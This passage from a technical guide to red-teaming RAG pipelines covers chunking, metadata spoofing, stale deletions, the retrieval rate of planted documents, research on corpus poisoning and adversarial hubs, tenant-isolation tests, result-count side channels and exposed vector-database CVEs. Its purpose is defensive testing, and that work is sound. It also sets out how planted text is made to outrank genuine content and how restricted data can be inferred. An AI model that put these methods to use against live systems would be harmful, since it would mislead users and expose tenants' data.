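Guo and Wei's benchmark uses chunks of 256, 512 and 768 tokens with an overlap of 128. A 300-token payload can't fit in a 256-token chunk, but it would stay whole about 55% of the time at 512 tokens and about 73% at 768. The formula doesn't apply to splitters that cut at headings or subject changes, so for those the team can only inspect the resulting chunks.

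To find where chunking splits a payload, the tester places unique strings at its beginning, middle and end, notes which chunk holds each, and repeats this with the payload at several positions in the document. *Confundo* (2026) explains that a split can make planted text harder to retrieve, so a marker's low hit rate in later tests may only reflect where the chunk boundaries fell. A split that happens to break up a payload isn't a defence, because a shorter payload would fit in one chunk, and *Confundo* is about planted text that can withstand this kind of processing.

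Some applications search small chunks, then give the model the larger "parent" passage around each match. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) uses this method, called parent-child retrieval. It can rejoin a payload that the splitter had divided between chunks, so the tester has to inspect the parent passages as well as the chunks.

A splitter is meant to keep related text together, so a payload that stays in one chunk has not exposed a fault. The splitter fails the probe when a single chunk mixes text from authors with different levels of trust. If a recruiter's note quotes the résumé and both land in one chunk under the recruiter's name, no later filter can separate them. The splitter also fails when it cuts a statement off from a condition that limits it, as with the help-desk article whose login steps lost their restriction to administrators. To compare splitters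 before choosing one, teams can use *RAGit* (2026), an open-source workbench that runs different parsers and chunking settings under controlled conditions.

### Metadata

Anyone who creates a Word or PDF file can put whatever they like in its author, title and date fields. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) show that PDF metadata can mislead automated systems that rely on it. The red team tests whether the pipeline copies these fields into the store as facts.

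The test résumé lists the head of HR as its author, a date next year, and an internal department as its source. If the pipeline accepts extra fields with an upload, the tester also fills in a tenant and an access group that the uploader does not belong to. The tester uploads the résumé from an ordinary applicant's account, then reads the stored record for every chunk, not just the first, because a splitter may copy some fields and lose others.

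The system should set the owner from the account that logged in, the source from the connector that ran, the arrival time from the server's clock, and the permissions from the access rules of the folder or form. The pipeline fails the probe if values from the file have replaced any of these. A résumé dated next year might then outrank newer ones in an application that prefers recent documents, and a false access group could expose the document to people whom the search-time filter was supposed to exclude. An author or date from the file can still be useful if the store keeps it in a separate field marked as unverified.

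An empty permission field deserves attention too. The tester should find out whether the application treats "no group listed" as nobody or as everybody.

### Updates and deletions

The extraction studies above tested files as they arrived. What the store holds after someone changes or removes a file needs its own test, which takes longer because the tester has to wait for the pipeline to run between steps:

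1. Upload a résumé long enough to make six chunks, with a different unique string in each, and confirm that all six arrive.
2. Replace it with a shorter version that makes four chunks and has new strings. After the next run, search for the old strings.
3. Change who may read the source, and check whether the stored permissions change with it.
4. Delete the source, wait for the next run, and search for every string from both versions.

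Testing with a shorter replacement résumé catches a simple bug. Suppose the pipeline names chunks by file and position, and overwrites any existing chunk with the same name. When a four-chunk résumé replaces a six-chunk one, the pipeline will overwrite chunks one to four and leave five and six in place. The recruiter may then get an answer that combines a candidate's current résumé with claims the candidate has withdrawn. A test that replaced six chunks with six would miss this bug.

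To avoid this, the pipeline has to record which chunks came from which file. *ragR* (2026), a RAG package for the R programming language, stores metadata that links each chunk to its source document and position. It can also resume an ingestion job that stopped partway, which suggests another test for any pipeline. Testers can interrupt an update, let it resume, and check whether the store holds a mixture of the old and new versions.

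Every store on the list needs its own search. *Policy Central* caches the requirements its model has written and reuses them in every later scan. In that design, deleting a document's embeddings would not necessarily remove the sentences derived from it.

The pipeline fails the test if old text is still in the store after the company's deadline for updates. If there is no deadline, the tester should report that, because nobody can then say whether text that is a day out of date is a fault or a delay. Web crawls need a more careful rule, because a page that fails to load may be gone for good or back in an hour. Deleting at the first error would let anyone who can take a site offline for a night remove its documents from the store, but if the pipeline never deletes, a poisoned page would stay retrievable long after the site's owner had taken it down. The tester should try one page that returns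 after a missed crawl and another that stays offline.

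## Testing whether a planted document is retrieved

A marker document that reaches the store still has to outrank the genuine chunks before the model can read it. The tester can measure how often this happens without using the model, by sending questions directly to the application's search function and reading the ranked results.

In the help-desk example, the tester has filed a ticket about restoring two-factor login and confirmed that it is in the store. The test requires the question the ticket is about, paraphrases of it (ideally in real customers' words), and questions on other subjects, such as payslips, for which the ticket should not appear. For each question, the tester saves the whole ranked list with its scores before and after planting the ticket.

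The direct search has to match the application's own search. It should run under an ordinary customer's account, with the same filters and the query the application sends, which may not be what the customer typed. In tests on a store of emails, Chang and colleagues saw an agent turn a long question about how many deal discrepancies occur daily, and of what types, into the search "deal discrepancies report". A marker that ranks first for the long question may rank much lower for the shortened query.

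It also helps to request a hundred results even if the application keeps only five. The longer list distinguishes a marker ranked ninth from one that is absent, and it shows whether the marker would be included at any smaller cut-off. If the application uses a reranker, the tester records the marker's rank before and after reranking.

As a control, the tester searches for the ticket's own text, which should return the ticket at or near the top. If the ticket is missing, a filter or the index is probably the cause, not the ranking. Many vector stores use approximate indexes, which save time by not comparing the query with every embedding, so they sometimes skip a chunk that belongs in the results. Calculating the ticket's score directly from its stored embedding will show whether the index skipped it.

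### Four measurements

As a formula, the retrieval hit rate at k is:

$$\mathrm{HitRate@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\mathbf{1}[r_q \le k]$$

Q is the set of questions, r_q is the marker's rank for question q, and the bracketed term counts as 1 if the rank is k or better and 0 if not. The tester should calculate separate rates for the intended question, the paraphrases and the unrelated questions, because a combined figure of 50% could mean that the ticket appears for half of the relevant questions, or for all of them and many unrelated ones.

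The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the marker's rank, so it is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.2 for fifth. It is 0 if the marker is not in the list. The average reciprocal rank over many questions distinguishes a marker that usually ranks first from one that usually ranks fifth, which the hit rate at 5 does not.

The score margin tells the tester how close the result was:

$$m_k(q) = S(q, M) - S(q, G_k)$$

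The margin is the score of the marker, M, minus the score of G_k, the k-th best genuine chunk. If only one marker is planted, it is in the top-k when its margin is positive. If it got in by 0.001, the next article added to the wiki might push it out, and if it missed by 0.001, changing one word of the question might let it in. Embedding models spread their scores differently, so a margin of 0.05 in one system can't be compared with 0.05 in another.

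The last measurement is the number of genuine chunks displaced, meaning those in the top-k before the tester planted the marker but not afterwards. A marker that fits in one chunk can normally displace only one, while a longer document that splits into three can displace three, although it counts as only one hit.

Displacement matters because the model may answer correctly if it still receives the right passage. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted texts that repeated the test question in SciFact, a store of 5,183 scientific documents. At least one planted text reached the top ten for every question, whether they planted one per question or five, so the hit rate was the same for both attacks. Before the attack, the top ten held a relevant document for 66.3% of questions. That share fell to 64.7% with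 one planted text per question and to 54.7% with five.

Markers can also displace each other. When Sung and colleagues planted five texts for every question in a second store, NFCorpus, planted texts made up 31% of the collection. With one of their search methods, planted texts took an average of 7.2 of the top ten places, although only five were meant for the question being asked. A team that plants many markers at once should therefore count every marker in each results list, not just the one it expected.

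### A worked example with three chunks

Suppose again that embeddings have only two numbers. The customer's question is (0.8, 0.6). The store holds two genuine chunks, A at (0.6, 0.8) and B at (1, 0), and the tester plants a marker at (0.96, 0.28). All four have a length of one, so the cosine similarity is just the sum of the products:

- A scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.
- B scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80.
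- The marker scores 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.936.

The marker comes second, with a reciprocal rank of 0.5. The other measurements depend on k:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marker in the top-k | No | Yes |
| Score margin | 0.936 − 0.96 = −0.024 | 0.936 − 0.80 = +0.136 |
| Genuine chunks displaced | 0 | 1 (B) |

The marker narrowly misses being retrieved at k = 1. If a customer words the question a little differently, so that its embedding is (0.83, 0.56), the marker scores 0.952 and A scores 0.945, so the marker ranks first. The test therefore needs paraphrases of the question.

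The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result. Suppose the marker points the same way but is 1.1 times as long, at (1.056, 0.308). Its cosine similarity is still 0.936, but its dot product with the original question is 1.03, so it ranks first, ahead of A.

In published attacks, the choice of similarity measure has usually made little difference. Zou and colleagues found that the F1 of their black-box attack was 0.96 under both dot product and cosine similarity on Natural Questions, and rose from 0.89 under dot product to 0.93 under cosine on MS-MARCO. The difference was larger for text they had tuned with access to the retriever's internals, where F1 on MS-MARCO fell from 0.94 under dot product to 0.76 under cosine. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also reports similar end-to-end success under both measures.

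### Whether repeating the question is enough

Researchers disagree about how easily an outsider can get a planted document retrieved. In their black-box attack, Zou and colleagues put the target question in front of a short false passage, which doubled the passage's F1 on Natural Questions. Chang and colleagues tried the same technique and concluded that it yields only modest gains and fails to get malicious text retrieved from realistic collections.

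Both claims rest on experiments, but the experiments differ in almost every setting. Sung and colleagues tested the device too, in a third way:

| | Zou and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Sung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores | 3, with 2.7 to 8.8 million texts | 11, with up to 8.8 million documents | 2, with 3,633 and 5,183 documents |
| Main embedding model | Contriever | gte-modernbert-base | BGE-small |
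| Planted texts per question | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Text planted with the question | A false passage on the same subject | An instruction unrelated to the subject | An instruction unrelated to the subject |
| Results examined | Top 5 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
| Outcome | F1 of 0.89 to 1.0 | About 20% of questions on the hardest store named | 98.8% to 100% of questions |

The number of planted texts does not explain the disagreement. Chang and colleagues reran Zou and colleagues' experiment using the earlier set-up, but with one planted text per question instead of five. Repeating the question in that text still put it in the top five results for 99% of questions on Natural Questions, 97% on MS-MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA.

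The text that accompanies the question is a more likely explanation. In the rerun, the false passage reached the top five for 56%, 46% and 100% of questions even without the repeated question, because it was already about the right subject. The unrelated instruction in Chang and colleagues' main experiment was never retrieved by itself, so the repeated question had to raise its similarity to the query much more. Their email tests are consistent with this. With GPT-4o, planted emails that repeated the question reached the top five every time in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, where the accompanying instruction left the email least similar to the query, they reached it only 56% of the time.

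Yet Sung and colleagues also used unrelated instructions and found almost no failures. They made the task easier by planting five texts and counting any that reached the top ten results, and their two stores are small ones where Chang and colleagues' own attack also did best. The length of the repeated text may also matter. Chang and colleagues compared methods at equal prefix lengths, up to around 15 tokens, but ArguAna, the store with the 20% result, uses whole arguments as queries, averaging 193 words. If Chang and colleagues cut the query to fit, the planted text contained only a small part of it. The papers varied some of these settings separately, such as the number of planted texts, but none started from one team's set-up and changed one setting at a time until it matched another's, so the cause of the difference is still unknown.

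The claim of modest gains is nevertheless too general, and a red team that relied on it would underestimate the risk from ordinary support tickets. The unrelated instruction's hit rate of zero also shows why the planted text should match the topic of the question. A marker that doesn't mention two-factor login will almost never be retrieved for a question about it, so a hit rate of zero in that test would give false reassurance. The team should plant a plain, harmless note about the subject and a second version with the customer's question as its heading, as on an FAQ page.

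### Weak competition

Chang and colleagues also built a stronger attack that replaces the question with a short string, which software finds by calling the embedding model many times. They tested it with 100 questions on each of 11 collections from BEIR, a standard set of search benchmarks, planting one text per question. On average, the planted text reached the top five for 28.4% of questions with a string of three tokens, 63.0% with five and 94.1% with ten. With ten tokens, the rate ranged from 74% on MS-MARCO to 100% on five of the collections. At commercial prices, finding a string cost as little as $0.21 per question.

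Newer or larger embedding models gave no protection. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, the attack was close to perfect against all eight models tested, including commercial models from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. Knowing which model the target used mattered more. Strings found with the smallest Qwen3 model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the target used OpenAI's model, though strings found with OpenAI's model did so 74% of the time on average across the targets. A company may therefore gain a little protection from keeping its embedding model secret, but not enough to rely on.

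They found no link between the size of a collection and its resistance. MS-MARCO, the largest, was the hardest to attack, but the second hardest was ArguAna, one of the smaller ones. Resistance depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, measured by the score of the fifth-best genuine document (G_5 in the margin formula). On MS-MARCO, this score averaged 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. On NFCorpus it averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed.

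A red team can use this measure before it plants anything. It runs a few hundred real questions, notes the score of the k-th result for each, and sorts the questions by that score. The store has little relevant text for the lowest-scoring questions, so a planted text on those subjects would need a lower score to be retrieved. At the help desk, these questions might concern a feature that the company launched last week and has not yet documented. Writing the missing articles would give customers better answers and make the subject harder to poison.

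### How much of the question an attacker must know

An attacker rarely knows exactly how a customer will phrase a question, so the hit rate for the intended wording is close to the worst case for the defender. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each question and searched with those instead. The F1 of their black-box attack fell from 0.96 to 0.83 on Natural Questions and from 0.89 to 0.70 on MS-MARCO, but stayed at 1.0 on HotpotQA. Paraphrasing lowered the hit rate of Chang and colleagues' tuned strings by less than 10% on most collections, and tuning a string on several paraphrases at once restored it.

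Sung and colleagues measured how few of a query's words an attacker has to guess to get a planted text retrieved. They took 162 long SciFact queries with at least eight significant terms each, and planted five texts per query that contained only some of those terms, chosen at random. With two terms, about a fifth of the query's total, a planted text reached the top ten results for 39.5% of queries. With four terms, the figure was 89.5%. Results on NFCorpus were higher still but mean less, because the typical query there has only two significant terms, so an attacker who guesses two usually has the whole query.

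These searches combined keywords with vectors, and a pure vector search might return different results. Still, anyone who has read a help desk's public FAQ could guess four words of a question about two-factor login. If a marker is retrieved often for the exact question but rarely for paraphrases, the report should give both figures.

### Texts that match many questions

So far, each planted text has targeted one subject, but some texts appear in the results for questions on many subjects. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, certain points, called hubs, are unusually close to a great many others. Hubs arise naturally, but attackers can also make them.

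According to Zou and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker with access to a retriever's internals can generate meaningless strings that the retriever returns for arbitrary questions. When Zou and colleagues tried this attack on their own target questions, the strings filled nearly all of the top five results, with an F1 of 0.97 or higher on all three benchmarks. The model gave the attacker's answer to at most 3% of questions, because the strings contain no false claim for it to repeat. They could still do harm by pushing genuine chunks out of the results.

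The largest effect comes from images. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, used 100 random captions to make one altered image. That image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 other captions, while the unaltered image that ranked first most often did so for only 102. The result may not carry over to text, because an attacker can change an image by tiny amounts but has to build a text from whole tokens.

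To look for hubs, the tester runs a large sample of questions and counts how often each chunk appears in the top-k. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe an open-source scanner that works this way. They draw its queries from real users where possible, and fill gaps with randomly chosen stored items and with the centres of clusters of similar items, so that the sample covers the whole store. A chunk's hub rate is the share of queries that return it:

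$$h(d) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\mathbf{1}[d \in \text{top-}k(q)]$$

Each query retrieves k chunks, so the average hub rate in a store of N chunks is k/N. With 1,000 queries, k = 5 and 10,000 chunks, the average chunk appears 0.5 times, a rate of 0.05%. A chunk that appears 200 times is a clear outlier. Habler and colleagues give 2–5% as the expected rate for normal documents and 20–50% or more for hubs, but the 2–5% figure can't hold for a store of this size, so a team should compare each chunk's hub rate with the rates of other chunks in the same store.

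The scanner does this by scoring how far each chunk's hub rate lies above the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). One extreme hub doesn't move either figure much, as it would an average. A score above 5 marks a chunk as suspicious. In the example above, though, at least half of the chunks will probably never appear, which would make both the median and the deviation zero and the score undefined. The simplest alternative is to sort the chunks by count and read the top fifty.

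A high count may be innocent. If a third of customers ask about passwords, the password article will appear constantly. The scanner therefore groups the queries by subject and measures how evenly a chunk's appearances are spread:

$$s(d) = -\frac{\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c}{\ln n}$$

Here n is the number of groups and p_c is the share of the chunk's appearances that come from group c. The password article, with nearly all its appearances in one group, scores close to 0. A chunk that appears equally often for every subject scores 1. Glossaries and contact pages can also score highly, so somebody has to read a high-scoring chunk before deleting it.

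In Habler and colleagues' tests on three benchmarks, the scanner found 90% of planted hubs while flagging 0.2% of items, and all of them while flagging 0.4%. At 0.2%, a store of 10,000 chunks produces 20 to review, which one person could read in a morning, while a store of a million produces 2,000. An attacker can also build a hub for a single subject, which a count over the whole store may miss. Counting separately within each subject found all such hubs in their tests.

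Hub counting will not find the two-factor ticket, because a text planted for one question appears for few others and so has a low count. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) proposes comparing how often a document appears for sensitive questions with how often it appears for harmless ones. A score near 1 means that it appears almost only for the sensitive ones. The company's own article on account recovery would also score near 1, so this method, like hub counting, only identifies documents to review.

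### Adding keyword search

Many applications no longer search by meaning alone. Mu and colleagues describe hybrid search, which combines vectors with keyword matching, as the mainstream design. The usual keyword method is BM25, which scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Thornton combines the two scores with an adjustable weight α:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \alpha\,\hat{v}(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{b}(q,d)$$

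The vector score v̂ and the keyword score b̂ both run from 0 to 1. If α is 0.5, a planted text that matches the question perfectly by meaning but shares none of its words gets a combined score of 0.5. A genuine article with a vector score of 0.8 and a keyword score of 0.9 gets 0.85 and ranks above it.

Another common method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and adds 1/(60 + rank) from each list. A text that ranks first by meaning but is missing from the keyword list gets 1/61, or about 0.0164. One that ranks 60th in both lists gets 2/120, or about 0.0167, so it ranks higher. Hybrid search therefore penalises text that does well on only one measure.

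Thornton tuned 50 pairs of documents for vector search, planted them in a store of 67,941 posts from a security forum, and counted a success when both documents in a pair reached the top five results. Vector search alone returned 19 of the 50 pairs. Hybrid search returned none at any of the three values of α he used. A true success rate of about 6% could still produce zero out of 50, and a pair is harder to retrieve than one document, so hybrid search may have returned single documents. When he tuned documents for keywords as well as meaning, 20% to 44% of the pairs succeeded, though in a much smaller sample of the store.

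Hybrid search gave no protection in Sung and colleagues' experiments. With five planted texts per question in NFCorpus, planted text reached the top ten results for 87.6% of questions under BM25 alone, 82.4% under an older vector method called latent semantic analysis, and 91.0% under the two combined. Thornton's result probably differed because his first set of documents matched the question only by meaning, while Sung and colleagues' texts contained the question itself and so scored well on both keywords and meaning.

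Keyword search resisted attacks best in *RAGuard* (2026). Attackers' success rate against BM25 was zero until 30% of the store was hostile, when it rose to 1.1%. Against vector search, it ranged from 2.9% to 10.1%. The planted texts were rewrites of existing articles that changed the meaning but kept most of the keywords, so they gained little in a keyword ranking. Some of these figures are based on as few as 33 questions.

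In Thornton's second store, a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, all 25 pairs of planted security documents reached the top five under every setting, hybrid or not. They also appeared for 92% to 100% of the harmless questions he used as a check. A general encyclopedia has few articles on computer security, so the planted documents had little competition. Without the harmless questions, a tester would have recorded a perfect hit rate and missed the reason for it.

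A company considering hybrid search can plant both versions of the marker, with and without the question, and run the same questions with keyword search on and off. If turning keyword search on removes only the version without the question from the results, hybrid search will stop careless attackers but not those who can guess what customers ask.

### Rerankers, chunk size and the number of results

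A reranker reorders only the chunks that the first search passes on, so if the search passes on fifty, a marker that ranked 60th never reaches the reranker. The reranker can move a marker from 40th place to second, or from second to 40th, depending on how it scores chunks.

Sung and colleagues tested maximal marginal relevance, a method that picks the most relevant chunk first and then favours chunks unlike those already picked. Using it did not change the share of questions with a planted text in the top ten. This is expected when the planted text ranks first, because the method always keeps the top result. If an attacker plants several copies, the method might still remove some of them.

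Rerankers that read the question and the chunk together are more common in practice, but there is little evidence on them. Chang and colleagues tested neither these nor hybrid search, and acknowledge that both might weaken their attack. Such a reranker would probably rank a meaningless string or an unrelated instruction lower, but there is no obvious reason it would do the same to a fluent, false ticket about two-factor login, which is what the customer asked about.

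To catch texts that repeat the question, Sung and colleagues tried rejecting any document that contained nearly all of the query's significant words. At a threshold of 95%, the filter removed every text that repeated the whole question. However, it was designed around that attack, and a filter strict enough to catch partial matches can also remove many genuine documents, such as FAQ pages that repeat the customer's question.

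None of these experiments varied chunk size, so the team has to measure its effect on planted text itself. In principle, a long chunk matches any one question less closely because its embedding has to represent everything in the chunk. As a rough model, suppose the embedding of a mixed chunk is the average of its parts. If the marker from the worked example, at (0.96, 0.28), shares a chunk with an equal amount of text at (0.96, −0.28), the average points along (1, 0). The marker's cosine similarity to the question then falls from 0.936 to 0.80, level with B. Long genuine chunks also match less closely, which lowers the score the marker has to beat. Longer chunks could therefore make the marker either harder or easier to retrieve, so the team should repeat the whole test after any change in chunk size.

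If the ranking stays the same, raising k can never lower the hit rate, because everything in the top five is also in the top ten. But a higher k also returns more genuine chunks alongside the marker. When Zou and colleagues raised k above the number of planted texts, the search still returned nearly all of those texts, but they made up a smaller share of the prompt and the attack succeeded less often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, however, reports that success rates stayed similar as k rose from 5 to 30.

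Lowering k excludes markers that rank just below the new limit, but it also excludes genuine chunks in those positions. In the worked example, reducing k from two to one removes the marker and leaves only A for the original wording of the question, but for the customer who phrased it slightly differently, the one remaining result is the marker.

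## Testing who can read the vector store and what its vectors reveal

A genuine document can also do harm if it reaches the wrong reader. Suppose the payroll company sells its assistant to other employers, and two of them, a bakery chain and a clinic, keep their staff handbooks, pay scales and HR letters in a shared store. A question about sick pay matches both employers' policies almost equally well, and the similarity score doesn't depend on who is asking. The system needs some other way to keep the clinic's letters out of answers to the bakery's staff.

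### How a shared store separates tenants

The strictest arrangement gives each tenant a separate index. A search of the bakery's index can't return the clinic's chunks because they aren't in it. A namespace is a labelled partition inside a larger index, and each search specifies which partition to cover. With metadata filters, all the chunks are stored together and each search includes a condition such as "tenant is bakery". Filters can also separate roles within a tenant, such as managers and staff, who share most but not all documents.

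Ordinary database permissions don't fit vector search well, because a search retrieves whatever is similar to an embedding rather than particular documents, as Schneider (2026) explains in *RAG security*. Many vector databases offer namespaces, collections or filters, but they typically rely on the application to use them correctly. Schneider gives the example of a financial service whose customers share a store. A user at one company asks an innocent question about revenue projections, and the search returns another company's confidential figures.

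The arrangements differ most in what happens when a developer adds a feature and forgets to specify the index, namespace or metadata filter. A search without an index name usually fails with an error, while one without a metadata filter succeeds and covers every tenant's documents. A search without a namespace can do either, depending on the store. Separate indexes cost more to run, so a company with thousands of small tenants may reasonably choose filters, but it then has to test every feature that searches the store, including those unrelated to the chat assistant.

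### Filtering before or after the search

A permission filter can run before the search, so that only chunks the user may read are searched, or after it, to remove unreadable chunks from the results. Filtering after the search can leak information even when it removes every unreadable chunk.

Suppose a bakery supervisor searches for "closing the Leeds shop". The search returns the ten closest chunks, seven of which come from a folder that only directors may read. The filter removes those seven, and the supervisor gets three results, none of them restricted. She then searches for "closing the Bristol shop" and gets ten. If she knows that the application normally returns ten, she can work out how many chunks the filter removed:

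$$r(q) = k - v(q)$$

Here k is the number of chunks the search fetched, v(q) is the number she can see for question q, and r(q) is the number of restricted chunks among the closest k. For Leeds, r is seven, so she learns that seven restricted chunks are closer to her question than any readable chunk that missed the list. By trying other towns, names and dates and noting which ones raise the count, she can narrow down what the directors are discussing. OWASP's 2026 entry warns of this kind of inference between customers.

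A short list can have innocent causes, such as a minimum similarity score or the removal of duplicates. To check, the tester repeats the search on a test copy of the store without the seven restricted chunks. If the supervisor now gets ten results, the restricted chunks caused the gap. Even if the chat window doesn't show a count, the number of citations can reveal a short list, and so can a reply saying that the assistant lacks information.

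Some applications fetch more chunks than they need, say fifty, then filter them and keep ten. The filter then leaves fewer than ten results only when restricted chunks take more than forty of the fifty places. A tester who plants only seven would see no shortfall, so the test needs at least 41 restricted chunks on one subject.

Filtering before the search should remove the signal, since the supervisor would get the ten closest readable chunks for either town. It also gives her better answers, because readable chunks that would have ranked eleventh or twelfth move up. But some approximate indexes apply the filter while searching the chunks near the query, and stop after checking a set number. A narrow filter can then return fewer than ten chunks even though more readable ones exist, and the number returned may still depend on how many restricted chunks were nearby. The name of a setting is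 therefore weak evidence that the signal is gone, and comparing result counts with and without the restricted documents is a better test.

Keyword scores can also leak information about other tenants. BM25 gives a word more weight when fewer documents contain it, and a shared index may count documents across all tenants. Suppose the store has 10,000 documents, and the bakery owns the only one that contains a certain invented word. In a common version of BM25, that word's weight is 8.8. If the clinic uploads 100 documents containing the same word, the weight falls to 4.6, which lowers the bakery document's score for that word. A bakery user who can see scores could tell that another tenant had started writing about the subject, even though the filter blocked all of the clinic's chunks.

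### One marker for each identity

To test the permissions themselves, the team plants a different marker for each tenant and role, then searches for every marker as every identity. With two tenants and two roles, where managers may read staff documents but not the reverse, the correct results are:

| Searching as | Bakery staff marker | Bakery manager marker | Clinic staff marker | Clinic manager marker |
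|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery staff | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bakery manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Clinic staff | No | No | Yes | No |
| Clinic manager | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Ten of the sixteen searches should fail to find the marker, eight because it belongs to the other tenant and two because it belongs to a higher role. The six searches that should succeed are just as necessary. If a bakery manager can't find the bakery's own marker, the search may be broken, and failing to find the clinic's markers doesn't show that access controls are working.

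The four markers should have the same text apart from their unique strings. Their embeddings will then be nearly identical, so if the filter is missing, all four should appear together near the top of the results. If each marker covered a different subject, a low ranking could hide the missing filter. The tester searches for the shared text and asks for at least four results.

The tester first runs the whole set through the application and saves everything that comes back, including citations, file names, previews and suggested questions, because the model may receive the clinic's marker without mentioning it in the answer. OWASP recommends detailed, unalterable retrieval logs for spotting suspicious behaviour, and the tester can also use them to see which chunks reached the prompt.

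The second run uses the store's own interface and the application's key. If the application adds the filter, this search will probably return all four markers. That isn't necessarily a fault, but it means that tenant separation depends entirely on the application's code, and that anyone who steals the key can read every tenant's documents. The tester should also try fetching a chunk by its identifier and listing, counting and exporting chunks, because a developer may have applied the filter only to searches.

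Sometimes the browser or phone app sends the filter value in a field that names the tenant. The tester logs in as bakery staff and changes the field to the clinic, then tries removing it, leaving it empty and sending it twice with different values. Each attempt should produce either the bakery's own results or an error, because the server should take the tenant from the login and ignore the value the client sends. The same applies to agents that let a language model write search filters. The model can safely set a date range, but text from users and documents influences the filters it writes, so the application has to add the tenant condition where the model can't change it.

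### Old permissions, deleted documents and cached answers

Users can keep access to documents after a role change should have removed it. To test for this, the tester moves a bakery manager into a staff role and searches for the manager marker immediately, again after the next synchronisation, and again after a fresh login. Access may persist because the session still carries the old role, or because the store holds a copy of the company's groups that the pipeline refreshes only at night. The report should give the delay in minutes or hours. Ten minutes may be acceptable for a handbook but not for a dismissed employee's access to salary letters.

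The tester needs to check deletion through the application as well as with the store searches described earlier. After the pipeline has removed a marker, the tester asks the application about it again and opens old conversations that quoted it. Even if a search no longer returns the marker, its text and embedding may still be on disk, because some stores hide a deleted entry from searches at once and erase it later, and snapshots or backups can keep it for months.

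An answer cache is a separate risk because it can bypass the vector store. Cisco's *Securing Vector Databases* describes these caches as storing recent model outputs, with tools such as Redis or GPTCache, so that common questions cost less to answer. If the cache looks up answers by question alone, it can give a staff member an answer generated for a manager.

The bakery manager asks about the manager marker first, to fill the cache, and then bakery staff and clinic staff ask the same question in the same words. They also try a paraphrase, because some caches match questions by similarity. The tester then repeats the test in reverse order with a new marker. The manager may now get the "no information" answer cached for someone else, which leaks nothing but makes the assistant less useful.

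### The database as a server

These tests cover only people who reach the vector store through the application or with its key. But the store is usually a separate server, and if it accepts connections without a password, anyone can bypass the application's filters by connecting to it directly.

In April 2025, UpGuard (2025), a security company, found 1,170 internet-accessible databases running Chroma, a popular open-source vector store. It tried to list each database's collections and read their contents, and succeeded without authentication on 406. According to Chroma's documentation at the time, authentication was off by default. Most of the 406 seemed to be experiments with little unique data, so the count overstates the harm. But some held real data, including customer-support chat logs a company had loaded to improve its chatbot. Anonymous users may also be able to change an open database.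 In a demonstration, UpGuard added misleading documents, deleted correct ones and replaced others with documents that sent users to an attacker's resources. An attacker with that access can plant documents directly, without having to get a support ticket through the ingestion pipeline.

The most notable leak in the survey exposed personal information about Canva Creators. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* identifies the source as My Jedai, a small Russian service for building chatbots. UpGuard reported the problem on 1 May 2025, and My Jedai secured its database the next day. Orca Security, which sells cloud-security products, also reports exposed instances across several vector database platforms. The exposed data included credentials, medical records and biometric data.

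An attacker may be able to read a vector store even when authentication is switched on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a critical flaw in Milvus, another open-source vector database. In versions before 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5, an attacker without an account could bypass every authentication mechanism in one component and gain full administrative access, including the ability to read, change and delete data. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025) advises all users of affected versions to upgrade immediately.

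A more recent flaw in Chroma could also mislead a tester. A client that creates a collection can name the embedding model to use. Tonglet (2026) reports in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* that Chroma's Python server loads that model, which can contain code that runs on the server, before checking whether the client has permission. The server then rejects the request, so a tester who saw only the rejection would record a pass even though the attacker's code had already run.

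Of the exposed Chroma instances Tonglet found, 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range in which the flaw exists. The share that an attacker could exploit may be much lower, because Chroma's newer Rust-based server is not affected, and the official Docker images have used it since 1.0.0. Version 1.5.8 of the Python server still had no fix when he published in May 2026, three months after he first reported the flaw to Chroma. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) also lists version 1.0.0 or later as affected. A red team can report such a flaw without exploiting it by recording the server type and version, comparing them with the current advisory, and checking that only trusted machines can reach the port.

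The team next tests what each credential can do, using a collection created for the purpose. It tries to list, read, write and delete from the public internet, from the office network and from the application's own server. For the payroll company, sensible limits might be:

| Credential | Should allow | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | A health check at most | Everything else |
| Chat application's key | Searching and reading | Writing, deleting and changing settings |
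| Ingestion pipeline's key | Adding, replacing and deleting chunks in its own index | Access to other indexes |
| Monitoring key | Counts and response times | Reading text or embeddings |

Developers often find it easier to give every program the same administrator key. A fault in the chat application could then let an attacker rewrite the documents as well as read them. If the database offers only one kind of key, network rules have to limit each program's access instead.

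Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen drive or backup but does little against a stolen access key, because the server decrypts the data for anyone with a valid key. Schneider recommends monitoring for unusual bulk reads of embeddings and limiting their rate. The tester can check both controls by trying to export a large test collection with the application's key and seeing whether the export succeeds and whether anyone notices.

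### From an embedding back to text

An attacker who copies a vector store might get the embeddings without the text they represent. Companies sometimes assume these lists of numbers are safe to give to an outside provider. Embedding inversion tests that assumption by trying to reconstruct the text from the embeddings.

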